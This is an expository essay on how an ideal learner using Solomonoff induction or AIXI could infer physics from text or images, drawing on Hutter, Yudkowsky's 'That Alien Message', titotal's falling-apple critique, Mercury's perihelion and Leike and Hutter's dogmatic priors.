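Specifying chance events also takes bits, and unlikely events take more. The history of the universe contains vastly more chance events than the library contains characters, but the simulation is penalized only for those that affect the text. Suppose an atom in a distant star is equally likely to decay or not, and the library is the same either way. A program that specifies the decay is one bit longer than a program that leaves the outcome unspecified, so it has half the weight. An equally long program specifies that the atom doesn't decay, and together the two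 have the same weight as the shorter one.

The accidents that matter include those that shaped our languages, our coastlines and our bodies. The other two programs must also include these, as stored facts, so the simulation is no shorter than the model of physics and writers in that row.

There is a general reason to expect the simulation to do at least about as well as its rivals, even though its 150-billion-bit lead here comes from invented numbers. If the text really came from a process like the one in the simulation, the chance that a rival fixed in advance gives the text at least 2ᵏ times as much probability as that process does is at most 1 in 2ᵏ. For a lead of twenty bits, that is about one in a million, and the true source takes only about a million bits to write down. This assumes that physics is computable, once we allow for chance, and that the program contains the right laws.

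Hutter mentions a more extreme possibility, which he takes from Jürgen Schmidhuber. The binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but a short program prints them all. If a short program also generated all the seemingly random outcomes of quantum physics, about 1.2 million bits would be enough to specify the whole library. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that, for a sequence generated by a deterministic program, the number of wrong guesses is at most about 1.4 times the program's length in bits. Solomonoff induction would then make at most about 1.6 million wrong guesses among the library's 80 trillion binary digits, and would soon be able to complete novels from their opening pages. Most physicists think that quantum events are truly random, in which case this can't happen.

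#### Finding the library in the universe

The simulation produces an entire universe, and the data is just one library in it, so the program also needs a pointer to the library and instructions for reading it. Hutter likewise argues that any complete theory of what someone observes has to include the initial conditions, the laws by which the state changes, the random events, and the observer's location and powers of perception.

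Specifying the location takes few bits. Hutter calculates that 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun if about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed and we number them by age. Three more bits pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 pick out one person from seven billion. The total is 111 bits, less than it takes to store fourteen characters of plain text. The table adds a million bits for a routine that recognises marks on paper in the simulated matter and turns them into characters in the right order.

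The pointer matters more for theories that contain too much. A tiny program can print the whole numbers in binary one after another, as 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. The resulting string contains every finite string, including this library. Hutter calls this kind of theory a theory of nothing. It would rank above physics if we didn't count the pointer, but specifying where the library is takes about as many bits as writing the library out.

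### When a law pays for itself

A physical law gains weight from text when it saves more bits than it takes to write down. Suppose the library contains distances fallen, each a three-digit number that takes about 10 bits to store. Writing down the free-fall formula might take 500 bits, plus 2 bits to mark each number it applies to. The formula then saves 8 bits per number, so it shortens the total description once there are at least 63 numbers. The four rows of the table in the last section fit the law perfectly, but if they were the only data, storing them directly would take fewer bits than using the formula.

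Stating a law takes a fixed number of bits, but the number it saves grows with the library. One law can also be shorter than several separate ones. If a separate formula for pendulums takes another 500 bits, but one account of gravity covers both stones and pendulums in 700, the shared account saves 300 bits before it is used to predict anything. Hutter argues that a program combining two modern physical theories is nearly always shorter than two separate programs, because nearly all such theories use the same basic mathematics.

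Sometimes the shared account needs extra description of its own. Hutter compares the old Earth-centred model of the planets with the Sun-centred one. Astronomers' tables record the planets as seen from Earth, so the Sun-centred model needs an extra step to convert its positions into that view. It is still preferable if it is simpler by more than the length of this step, or if it leaves fewer errors to correct. A learner that had only the astronomical tables available in 1600 could make the same comparison, since both the theories and the errors can be measured in bits.

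A model of physics can shorten the total description of the library even though most writing about physical things contains no numbers and each sentence contains little information about physics. Suppose a model of everyday physics takes 10 million bits to specify and saves an average of one hundredth of a bit per sentence, by making "shattered" a little more likely after "dropped the glass", for example. At 100 characters per sentence, the library has 100 billion sentences, so the model saves a billion bits, a hundred times its own length.

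Regularities that people rarely write about may take more bits to describe than they save. The way honey folds as it lands on toast might take thousands of bits to describe and save a dozen bits in the whole library, so a program that included it as a separate rule would get less weight than one that left it out. But if the folding follows from laws that the program already needs for other reasons, it requires no extra bits. M could therefore predict something that its text never describes.

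### From predicting text to modelling its causes

People often make a similar argument about language models without counting bits. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist of OpenAI, said that a model can't predict the next token really well unless it understands the "underlying reality" behind that token. He granted that a model learns statistics, but thought it would have to work out what in the world produces them in order to compress them. His examples are people's thoughts, feelings and ideas rather than stones, which fits the bit count. Writers are the immediate cause of text, and a model of physics helps only where physical facts affect what they write.

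In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the argument against the idea that a model trained on human writing can't become more capable than humans. Someone who writes a text only has to produce it, while a predictor has to work out in advance what that person will write. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's author could easily create each entry by multiplying two primes, but a predictor that reads the product first would have to factorise it. The results section of a scientific paper is a better example for physical knowledge. The researchers recorded their instruments' readings, which may have surprised them. To predict those readings, a learner would need to know more than the researchers did when they designed the experiment.

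This shows that a model would still be rewarded for predicting better once it had reached the level of human knowledge, but not that any actual model will do so. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, one commenter grants a critic's point that the best possible score on a task reveals little about the score a particular system will reach. Yudkowsky's own example supports this point. Factorising large numbers would help with prediction, but he says that GPT obviously won't manage it for primes of any significant size.

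Solomonoff induction almost automatically learns any computable regularity that helps prediction. Some programs already contain the regularity, and they gain weight if it saves more bits in encoding the text than it adds to the program. A neural network has to find the regularity by making small adjustments to its connections. Some useful regularities may be too hard to find this way, or may take more steps of calculation than the network can carry out before it has to answer.

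The limited size of a network might favour physical laws. A network that can't store every fact in the library does best to use its capacity for whatever saves the most bits per bit stored. In the example above, the model of everyday physics saves a hundred bits for each bit it takes up, which few individual facts would match. But the network would still have to find the laws.

#### What a nearly ideal predictor can miss

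Training a network is mathematically linked to Solomonoff induction. If a network learns from data from many sources and reaches the lowest possible average penalty, its predictions are a weighted average of those sources' predictions. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) goes further and treats language models as workable versions of the method. But real networks don't reach the lowest possible penalty, so it matters how far their predictions can be from that weighted average when they fall slightly short.

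Suppose a predictor's total penalty, averaged over the sources by weight, is η bits worse than the ideal vote's. Li and Teng (2026) show in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that its extra squared error, averaged the same way, is then at most a small multiple of η. But for a single source with weight *w*, the extra error can be as large as a multiple of η/*w*. Under the universal prior, *w* is about 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the source's complexity in bits, so the possible error doubles with each additional bit.

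In their proof, they build a predictor with this flaw. It makes the ideal predictions except after an opening that occurs almost only in data from one rare source. After that opening, it predicts by tossing a coin. If the opening has a probability of about one in a million and η is a thousandth of a bit, the predictor can toss a coin about a thousand times on data from the rare source, and the flaw will hardly affect its average.

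If some piece of physics shows up only in an unusual kind of text, a model could therefore have an excellent average score without having learned anything about it. But Li and Teng's result describes the worst case, and real training may not produce such flaws. They also show that the possible error is much smaller if the learner is trained more on rare sources. If no source is more than *C* times as common in use as it was in training, the total error is at most of the order of log *C* + *C*η.

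For actual language models, η is larger than a thousandth of a bit. A model that does a hundredth of a bit worse than the ideal on each token falls ten bits behind over a thousand-token document. So a low average penalty on text is weak evidence that the model has learned any particular law, and we have to test for that law directly.

### Why nobody can run it

M isn't computable. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, and there is no general way to tell which will eventually print the data. We can approach M from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that prints the data, but we never know how close we are.

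No algorithm can match M on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can write a program that runs it and always prints the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The program's output is a computable sequence, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong. M makes only a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence, so M can't be a computable predictor. Every real learner therefore fails on some computable sequences that M learns to predict, although these may be sequences that no library contains.

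Solomonoff called the method a "gold standard", and the *Treatise* compares it with perfect play in chess. We know how to find the best move by searching the whole game, but the search is far too long to carry out, and chess programs play very well without it. The comparison is fair but limited. We can check a chess program by seeing whether it wins, but we can't even calculate the error bound for M on a given source, because Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable either.

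### The choice of machine

The only free choice in defining M is the universal machine. An output that has a short program on one machine may need a long one on another, so the choice affects M's weights and predictions. The difference in length is limited, however. If a 1,000-bit program on the first machine can interpret programs written for the second, then the shortest program for any output is at most 1,000 bits longer on the first machine than on the second.

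With a whole library as data, a 1,000-bit difference between machines is negligible for any regularity that matters often. If a law of gravity saves a billion bits, M will favor it on both machines. But if the only evidence about some regularity is 40 bits in one short table, a machine that gives the wrong law a 1,000-bit advantage will make M prefer that law. Someone could design a machine on which the simplest hypothesis is that the stone speeds up and slows down in time with the clock.

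The *Treatise* admits that for any string, however complicated, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. It proposes using only "natural" machines, which don't make intuitively complicated strings look simple. One test of whether a machine is natural is whether a short program on an agreed reference machine can interpret it, but there is no agreed reference machine, and choosing the most natural one would be circular. In practice, people who work on the theory rely on ordinary programming languages having fairly short interpreters for each other. That is probably good enough for a large library, though it doesn't show that descriptions of the world are more likely to be true if they are short in our programming languages.

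### Mistakes in the library

The convergence theorem is about the source of the data, which for a library is people writing. If all the writers believe that a stone ten times as heavy falls ten times as fast, M will predict that they write it. M would also reproduce the reporting bias described earlier, assigning a higher probability to "green banana" than to "yellow banana".

M can still give most of its weight to programs that contain the truth. As Yudkowsky points out, a system can predict someone's mistakes without making them. Suppose the library also contains tables of falling times for light and heavy stones, copied down by people who never compared them. A program with the correct law predicts the tables, and a few dozen extra bits are enough to encode the writers' false opinion about weight. The program would then predict the false opinion in an essay on nature and the correct times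 in a table.

If nothing in the library depends on how heavy stones really fall, including the correct law makes a program longer without shortening the rest of it, so programs that contain only the false opinion will usually get more weight. Even when the library includes the tables, M predicts the text that would come next, so after the question "Does a heavier stone fall faster?", it would predict the answer that the writers believed.

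## How much data an ideal learner would need

An ideal learner might work out a good deal of physics from much less data than the ten million books in the last section's library. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show how much less in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). Its characters receive a stream of bits from the stars, and nobody tells them what the bits mean.

### Decoding a message with no labels

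The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars start to change brightness, one per second. Each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so Earth receives one bit per second.

People soon notice that the message is repetitive. The second block of 32 bits differs from the first in only 7 places, whereas two random blocks would differ in about 16. Patterns inside the blocks suggest that each one consists of four 8-bit numbers. After 512 blocks, which take about four and a half hours to arrive, the message starts to roughly repeat itself, so people arrange the blocks in rows of 512. Each block then resembles the one above it as well as the one beside it, like the dots in a picture.

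The grid can't be an ordinary picture, because neighbours in a row are more alike, on average, than neighbours in a column. The message stops after 256 rows, or about half a megabyte. Years later, two theories survive. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. To check whether these theories are just fitted to the data, people show brilliant students the first 32 rows and see how well the students' own theories predict the other 224.

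Ten years after the first grid, a second one arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third grid shows how those movements change, and the physicists must revise their equations considerably. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. It takes three pictures to show that something has sped up, because two show only how far it has moved. Getting a second difference from the free-fall table took three distances for the same reason.

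An ideal learner would have to decode a library in much the same way. It would have to work out for itself that eight digits make a character and that the characters form words. Solomonoff induction doesn't change depending on whether its 0s and 1s came from a camera or a keyboard, so an argument about how much a learner could learn from a few pictures also bears on how much it could learn from a few pages.

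### Considering a theory and having evidence for it

Yudkowsky argues that people, even Einstein, use very little of the information that reaches their senses. He claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence" with a webcam would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. (A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts it as evidence comes in.) He says the theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but still "under direct consideration". He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

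In Newton's theory, masses attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, mass curves space and time, and falling objects follow the straightest paths available.

An ideal learner using Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every computable theory before it receives any data, so it would already be considering a computable version of general relativity. A finite superintelligence would have to think of the theory, but it might do so from mathematics alone. Yudkowsky points out that Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry that Einstein later used.

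Having evidence for a theory takes more than thinking of it. The data must be more probable if the theory is true than if its rivals are. If Yudkowsky means only that the superintelligence would have thought of relativity, he may well be right, but observing the apple would then contribute very little.

He also says that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. At that rate, 8,000 bits could in principle pick out one theory from 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ equally likely ones, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits. But he adds that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. As with LeCun's byte counts, the number of bits matters only if some of them depend on which theory of gravity is true.

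### What three frames show

A computational physicist who writes as titotal answered Yudkowsky in 2023, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* He reads Yudkowsky as claiming that three frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. titotal reads it this way because he thinks words like "dominant hypothesis" imply deduction, which takes more than producing the right equations, since a monkey at a typewriter could type out Newton's equations by chance.

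He grants that the learner would learn a lot from the first few frames. Suppose the apple turns slightly between two of them. Marks near the middle of the red patch move farther than marks near its edge, some marks disappear at one side, and new ones appear at the other. Nothing outside the patch changes like this. The learner could guess that the patch is a solid object turning in three dimensions.

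Suppose that three frames, a tenth of a second apart, show the apple 0, 49 and 196 millimetres below its starting point. It falls 49 millimetres and then 147, so the second difference is 98. The learner can see that the apple is speeding up, but it has only one second difference, so it can't check that the acceleration is constant. It also can't convert that figure into metres per second per second, because it doesn't know the size of the apple or the time between frames. More frames would confirm that the acceleration is constant, but titotal points out that the returns diminish fast, and after 2,000 frames the next one adds almost nothing.

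None of this shows that masses attract each other. titotal argues that a video of two apples falling side by side looks like evidence against Newton, because they accelerate downwards and not towards each other. The attraction between them is far too small to see. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because he didn't divide the force by the apple's mass, but this doesn't affect his argument.) He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, billions of times more than the attraction.

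Theories simpler than Newtonian gravity reproduce the frames equally well. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or objects might naturally accelerate. To explain the fall by Newtonian gravity, the learner has to suppose that something outside the picture is about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. A learner might well guess that the world extends beyond the frame, but the apple gives it no particular reason to prefer that guess.

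titotal ends with a trick. He had invited his readers to study a picture of an apple and one of grass, and then reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. Any physics that someone could program is therefore a possible explanation of such pictures.

### The size of the difference

If the apple falls one metre and each pixel covers one millimetre, the learner can't even distinguish Newton's law of gravity from constant acceleration. Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, so the apple's acceleration increases very slightly as it falls. It therefore falls about 5 × 10⁻⁸ metres further than it would under constant acceleration, which is a twenty-thousandth of a pixel.

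General relativity changes Newton's answer by a fraction of the order of *gh*/*c*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *h* is the height of the fall and *c* is the speed of light:

9.8 × 1 / (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶

Over one metre, this comes to less than a tenth of the width of a proton. A pixel is about ten trillion times larger.

Suppose each frame gives the apple's position with a random error of about one pixel. If two theories predict positions a distance *d* apart and the typical error is *s*, one measurement provides on average *d*²/(2*s*² ln 2) bits of evidence for the true theory. For the apple, that is about 9 × 10⁻²⁷ bits per frame, so doubling the odds on the right theory would take around 10²⁶ frames. Recording them at 30 frames per second would take roughly ten million times the age of the universe, even if the air never moved.

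### What a real picture might add

Several of titotal's readers thought he had underestimated the learner. Some replied that a real photograph contains much more information than his simulated ones. Shadows show where the light comes from, and drops of water on the apple bend light in ways that depend on physics. In the discussion below *That Alien Message*, one reader suggests that a video of a falling rock could reveal the air's density, the rock's composition and, from the spectrum of the light, what the lamp or star above it is made of. Another answers that a colour camera records only red, green and blue, so the full spectrum is lost, and that a learner would have to work out the properties of minerals from scratch before it could recognise any.

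Having more bits of data than a law takes to write down doesn't help a learner find that law if a shorter one predicts the data equally well. In another reply, a reader guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte to write down, while a few images supply megabytes. But a program that predicts the images also has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which take far more bits than the laws do. A program that combines the same camera and apple with the rule "everything speeds up downwards at a constant rate" would be even shorter than one that uses general relativity.

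It is less obvious that Newton's theory is simpler than Einstein's. One reader argued that it may only seem simpler because of how we learn mathematics, and that a mind used to curved geometry might find the two comparably simple. titotal conceded that general relativity is a natural theory for someone who already knows what Einstein knew about light and electricity, but a learner with three frames doesn't know those things. If the two theories were about equally short, relativity would be a serious candidate after three frames, which is all Yudkowsky claimed, but it would have been just as serious a candidate before the learner saw them.

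The most interesting reply is that the existence of apples and grass is evidence about physics. If the world followed only Newton's mechanics and the nineteenth-century theory of electricity, electrons would spiral into the nuclei of their atoms and there would be no solid matter. A learner that could work out which laws allow plants, people and cameras might rule out most of the simple alternatives. Even titotal's graphics would be some evidence, because somebody had to make them. Such evidence would mainly support quantum physics, though it might lead to relativity through the behaviour of light. To use it, the learner would have to calculate, for each set of laws, whether beings that make pictures of apples would ever evolve. Solomonoff induction does this by definition, but no physical computer could come close to doing it.

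### Data and computation

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes what follows from some data from what a learner could work out. For example, the shortest route through 200 cities follows from the map, but trying every route would take longer than the universe has existed. The essay accepts for the sake of argument that three frames contain enough information to discover gravity, but denies that any superintelligence could make the inference.

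The comparison with routes is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians have found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities without trying every route. The essay also concedes that nobody knows how many steps it takes to discover gravity and that the number might be small. Its better argument is that a learner with no knowledge has to build its concepts in order, as a child learns to multiply before learning about powers, and can skip steps only by using knowledge from elsewhere.

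One commenter objects that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, started with only the rules of chess and rediscovered centuries of strategy in an afternoon. But AlphaZero could use those rules to play as many games as it needed, while a learner watching an apple is trying to find the rules of physics.

A library is one source of the missing steps. Someone who reads the free-fall formula doesn't have to search for it, and someone who reads a calculation can check it with much less work than it took to find. So a real learner might be better off with a physics book than with a video that in principle contains the same information.

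### One sentence about Mercury

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and its closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers had found about 43 more arcseconds per century that Newton's theory didn't explain. titotal gives 38, the first estimate.

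General relativity predicts an extra movement in each orbit, measured as an angle, of

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Sun's mass, *a* is half the length of the orbit and *e* measures how stretched it is. For Mercury, this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits per century, which gives 43. The quantity that determines the size of the effect, *GM*/(*c*²*a*), is about 200 million times as large as *gh*/*c*² for the apple, and the effect also builds up from one orbit to the next.

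Suppose a text-only learner reads that Mercury's perihelion moves 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, with a typical error of 2. How much this favours relativity depends on the rival theory and on how much the learner trusts the sentence. In the last column of the table, there is a one in ten chance that the writer got the figure wrong, and a wrong figure could be anything from −100 to 100.

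| Rival to general relativity | Odds for relativity if the figure is reliable | Odds if it has a one in ten chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's theory with nothing added | about 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 | 360 to 1 |
| A theory that could give any figure from −100 to 100 | 40 to 1 | 36 to 1 |

These odds hold if the two theories were equally likely beforehand. Even the lowest odds correspond to about 5 bits of evidence, while a frame of the falling apple provides about 10⁻²⁶ bits.

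The adjustable theory does better than plain Newton because it could have produced 43, but worse than relativity because it could equally have produced almost any other figure. Jefferys and Berger, in *Sharpening Ockham's Razor On a Bayesian Strop*, offer a way to measure this kind of preference for simple theories. The comparison also requires a specific rival theory. *Bayes in the sky* (2008) points out that "Newton's theory is false" can't serve as one because it doesn't predict any particular figure.

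One sentence would still not be enough for Solomonoff induction to favor relativity over Newton's theory if relativity, like the free-fall formula, starts with a lower probability because of its length. If relativity takes, say, 500 bits more to write down, about a hundred independent facts that each favor it by 5 bits would make up the difference. A modern library has many more than that, including measurements of starlight bending near the Sun and of clocks running at different rates at different heights.

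A learner that hasn't thought of relativity can't use the sentence as evidence for it, however much it trusts the writer. Einstein was in a better position. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) reports that he told a friend in 1907 that he hoped his theory of gravitation would explain Mercury's orbit, and *A new general relativistic contribution to Mercury's perihelion advance* (2018) reports that he later used the orbit to filter his preliminary theories. This order of events is a problem for Bayesians, because a reasoner that was already certain of the figure before the theory appeared can't raise the theory's probability by learning the figure again. An ideal learner avoids the problem because it gives the theory some probability from the start, but a real one has to go back and estimate how surprising the figure would have been without the theory.

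#### What the reader has to know already

The sentence is so useful because astronomers had already observed Mercury for generations, calculated the pull of every known planet and subtracted it. titotal mainly argues that scientists learn laws by isolating one variable at a time, often with special equipment. To measure the attraction between two balls, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. A learner could read his result in a library, but a video of apples would not happen to show the experiment.

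The reader has to know which effects were subtracted to get the 43 arcseconds. If the Sun were slightly flattened, Newton's theory would account for part of them. In the 1960s, the physicist Robert Dicke and his collaborators claimed that flattening explained about 4. The remaining 39 would have counted against general relativity and in favour of a rival theory that Dicke had helped to devise. The same observations of Mercury could therefore support different theories, depending on what shape the Sun was believed to have. Later measurements favoured general relativity.

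An unseen planet could also explain the discrepancy. Uranus had strayed from its predicted path because of Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846 within one degree of where Newton's theory placed it. They also looked for a planet inside Mercury's orbit but found none. Someone who had read about Neptune but not about the failed search would have good reason to expect another planet.

A learner that has read only the one sentence could infer very little from the 43 arcseconds. It would also need to connect "perihelion" and "arcsecond" to a model of orbits, and to know enough of Newton's theory to see that it doesn't account for the figure. A library from 1900 contains all of this but not Einstein's explanation, which makes it a natural test for language models. A model trained on that library would still depend on astronomers having chosen to measure Mercury so carefully, since it couldn't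 observe the planet itself.

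## What AIXI adds by acting

A learner that could ask an astronomer for another measurement of Mercury would be better off than one that can only read. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed an ideal learner of this kind, called *AIXI*. It predicts much as Solomonoff induction does, but it also chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

### The decision rule

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and its environment taking turns. In turn *t* the agent sends an action *a*ₜ, and the environment sends back a percept *e*ₜ. The percept consists of an observation and a reward *r*ₜ, a number the agent tries to make large. The last turn is *m*.

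AIXI doesn't know what its environment is, so it considers every program that could take the environment's place. Such a program reads actions and prints percepts, and it has to print each percept before it reads the next action. As in Solomonoff induction, a program *p* with a length of *l*(*p*) bits has a weight of 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾. For any series of actions and percepts, let

ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₘ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾

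be the total weight of the programs that print those percepts when they read those actions. In turn *t*, AIXI takes the action *a*ₜ that gives the highest value of

Σ max Σ … max Σ (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ) ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₘ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₘ).

The first sum is over the possible percepts *e*ₜ, and the first maximum is over the next action *a*ₜ₊₁. Sums and maxima then alternate up to the sum over the last percept *e*ₘ.

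The formula is easiest to read from right to left, as *intuitive explanation of aixi* suggests. The rightmost term is the weight of the programs that would produce one complete history. Programs that contradict what AIXI has already seen produce none of these histories, so they add no weight. The bracket contains the reward that AIXI would collect from now on. Summing over the last percept, which the environment determines, shows how good each possible last action is on average, and the maximum picks the best action for AIXI to take. The formula repeats these two steps for each earlier turn, back to the choice that AIXI has to make now.

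Many versions also give distant rewards less weight. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) multiplies each reward by a factor γ less than one for every turn of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten turns away counts for about a third of its size.

AIXI's formula has no term for knowledge, so AIXI finds out how stones fall only if its reward depends on stones, directly or indirectly. It is also no easier to run than Solomonoff induction, since it needs the same uncomputable weights.

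### AIXI at a text terminal

Suppose AIXI can act only by typing messages and can observe only text on a screen. It gets a point for every correct answer to a question about the physical world.

If nobody reads AIXI's messages, it can only read and answer. Hutter calls an environment *passive* if the agent's output doesn't influence it. An AIXI that considered only passive environments would become a predictor based on Solomonoff induction, so it would learn only what that method learns from a library.

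If people reply to its messages, AIXI can ask about things that nobody bothered to write down, such as what colour bananas usually are or how far a glass has to fall before it breaks. This avoids much of the reporting bias described earlier. It can also ask two people separately and compare their answers. But if everyone believes that heavy stones fall faster, asking more people won't correct the mistake.

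AIXI can correct a mistake it learned from text if people are willing to do experiments. It can ask someone to drop a heavy stone and a light one together and type what happened. It still can't know more about the world than its text contains, but it can now influence that text. AIXI remains a text-only learner because a person, not an instrument, reports the result.

Reading still helps a learner that can experiment. Hutter imagines environments in which exactly one of many outputs is correct, and the agent learns only whether each attempt was right or wrong. With a safe that has a million possible combinations, for example, any agent might make 999,999 wrong attempts before it knows the right one. If it has read a letter that narrows the possibilities to eight, it will make at most seven. Hutter points out that such information can come in any form.

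### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes seeing that two things go together from knowing what happens to one if someone changes the other. He writes the chance of a storm when the barometer is low as P(storm | low), and the chance of a storm after someone sets the barometer to low as P(storm | do(low)). The two chances can be very different.

Suppose a ship's log records every morning whether the barometer's needle is low or high, and every evening whether there was a storm. A reader who knows nothing about weather could explain the log by supposing either that the needle's fall causes the storm or that a drop in air pressure causes both.

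| | The needle causes storms | Air pressure causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the needle is low | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of a storm if the log says "low" | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a storm if the log says "high" | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of a storm after someone pushes the needle down | 80% | 20% |

The first three rows are the same in both columns, so the two stories predict the same log. The last row differs because, if air pressure is the cause, pushing the needle has no effect on storms, and they are as common as on any other day. Storms come on 80% of the days when pressure drops, which is one day in five, and on 5% of the rest, so they come on 20% of days overall.

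A million more entries in the log wouldn't help the reader choose. The needle program may well be shorter, because it leaves out air pressure. If it is ten bits shorter and nothing else in the text depends on air pressure, Solomonoff induction favours it by about 1,000 to 1 however long the log gets.

AIXI can ask a sailor to push the needle down every morning for ten days, whatever it shows, and report the weather. Each storm multiplies the odds on the needle story by four, and each calm day multiplies the odds on the air pressure story by four. Two storms and eight calm days therefore multiply the odds on air pressure by 4⁶, or 4,096. The needle story started with higher odds because its program is shorter, so the final odds are about 4 to 1 for air pressure. Another ten days with the same results would leave very little doubt.

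AIXI's request isn't itself evidence for either story. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an environment program takes the agent's actions as inputs and assigns probabilities only to the percepts. So AIXI predicts what would happen if it typed a message, not what is usually true when such messages appear.

#### When an experiment is worth the trouble

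*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI, which has no separate curiosity drive, explores because reducing its uncertainty raises its expected future reward.

Suppose AIXI assigns probabilities of 75% and 25% to two hypotheses, and one experiment would show which is right. It has ten turns. In each, it can either run the experiment or answer a question whose answer depends on the right hypothesis. Each correct answer earns one point, and AIXI learns its score only at the end. If it answers all ten questions using the likelier hypothesis, it can expect 7.5 points. If it spends the first turn on the experiment, it can expect 9, so it experiments. With only three turns, it can expect 2.25 points from guessing and 2 from experimenting first, so it guesses. How much AIXI learns about the world therefore depends on how many turns ahead it plans.

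### Experiments that people have already written up

Libraries already contain many reports of interventions. Laboratory reports, recipes and repair manuals all describe people changing one thing and noting what followed. A sailor may have written that his barometer broke and stuck at "low" through a week of fine weather. For a reader who trusts it, this report is as useful as an experiment the reader had requested. A reader can also apply what it learns from one intervention to another. If reports about pumps and sealed jars support a general account of air pressure, the reader can use that account to predict that pushing a barometer's needle won't cause a storm, even if nobody has written about trying it.

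The reader has to know why someone made the change. If the captain pushed the barometer needle down whenever he smelled rain, storms would follow his pushes even though the pushes didn't cause them. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random when to intervene, and careful reports include that detail.

A reader also learns only from experiments that somebody carried out and published. For the established parts of physics this is probably enough, because physicists designed their experiments to separate the theories that a reader would be comparing. The limit matters more if the reader has a new theory, or wants to know about one particular barometer on one particular ship. In those cases AIXI could order the missing experiment, which a reader cannot do.

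### What AIXI is sure to learn, and what it may never try

Solomonoff induction's total error is bounded for any computable source. Hutter shows that a learner that acts can't have a similar guarantee. In one of his environments, taking action 1 on the first turn leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 on every turn, and taking action 0 leads to "hell", with no reward ever again. In another, the two actions are swapped. Either first action therefore leads to hell in one of the two environments. A chemist who can only find out whether two unknown liquids explode by mixing them has a similar problem.

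Theorists can prove a weaker result, that as AIXI follows its course of action, its estimate of the reward from that course converges to the true value. Leike and Hutter stress that this doesn't generally hold for actions it never takes. If AIXI never asks anyone to touch the needle, it could predict the ship's log as well as anyone can and still believe that needles cause storms.

AIXI values information, but Leike and Hutter prove that whether it ever asks a question depends on its *prior*, the weights it gives to programs before it has any data. They construct a *dogmatic prior*, which can hold AIXI to almost any fixed rule that a computer could follow, such as "read, and never type a question".

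The prior combines AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments with one added environment. The added environment behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture predicts as long as the agent only reads. If the agent ever does anything else, its reward is zero from then on. Suppose the added environment has about 99% of the weight, the ordinary mixture has about 1%, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Typing a question then has an expected reward of at most about 0.01 per turn, even if questions would earn a perfect score in every ordinary environment. If AIXI expects more than that from reading, it will keep reading. While it only reads, it gets no evidence against the added environment, because both parts of the prior predict the same text.

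This is a much worse problem than the choice of machine was for Solomonoff induction, where a bias of 1,000 bits hardly mattered once the learner had read a whole library. An ordinary program needs at most 7 extra bits to run on the machine that produces the dogmatic prior, but the bias can last forever because AIXI never collects the data that would correct it. Even if AIXI earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a rule that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. An AIXI that maximizes only the next reward avoids this problem, because threats about later turns don't affect its choices.

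Another prior makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions if it has a finite lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a prior that prevents any action by AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time.

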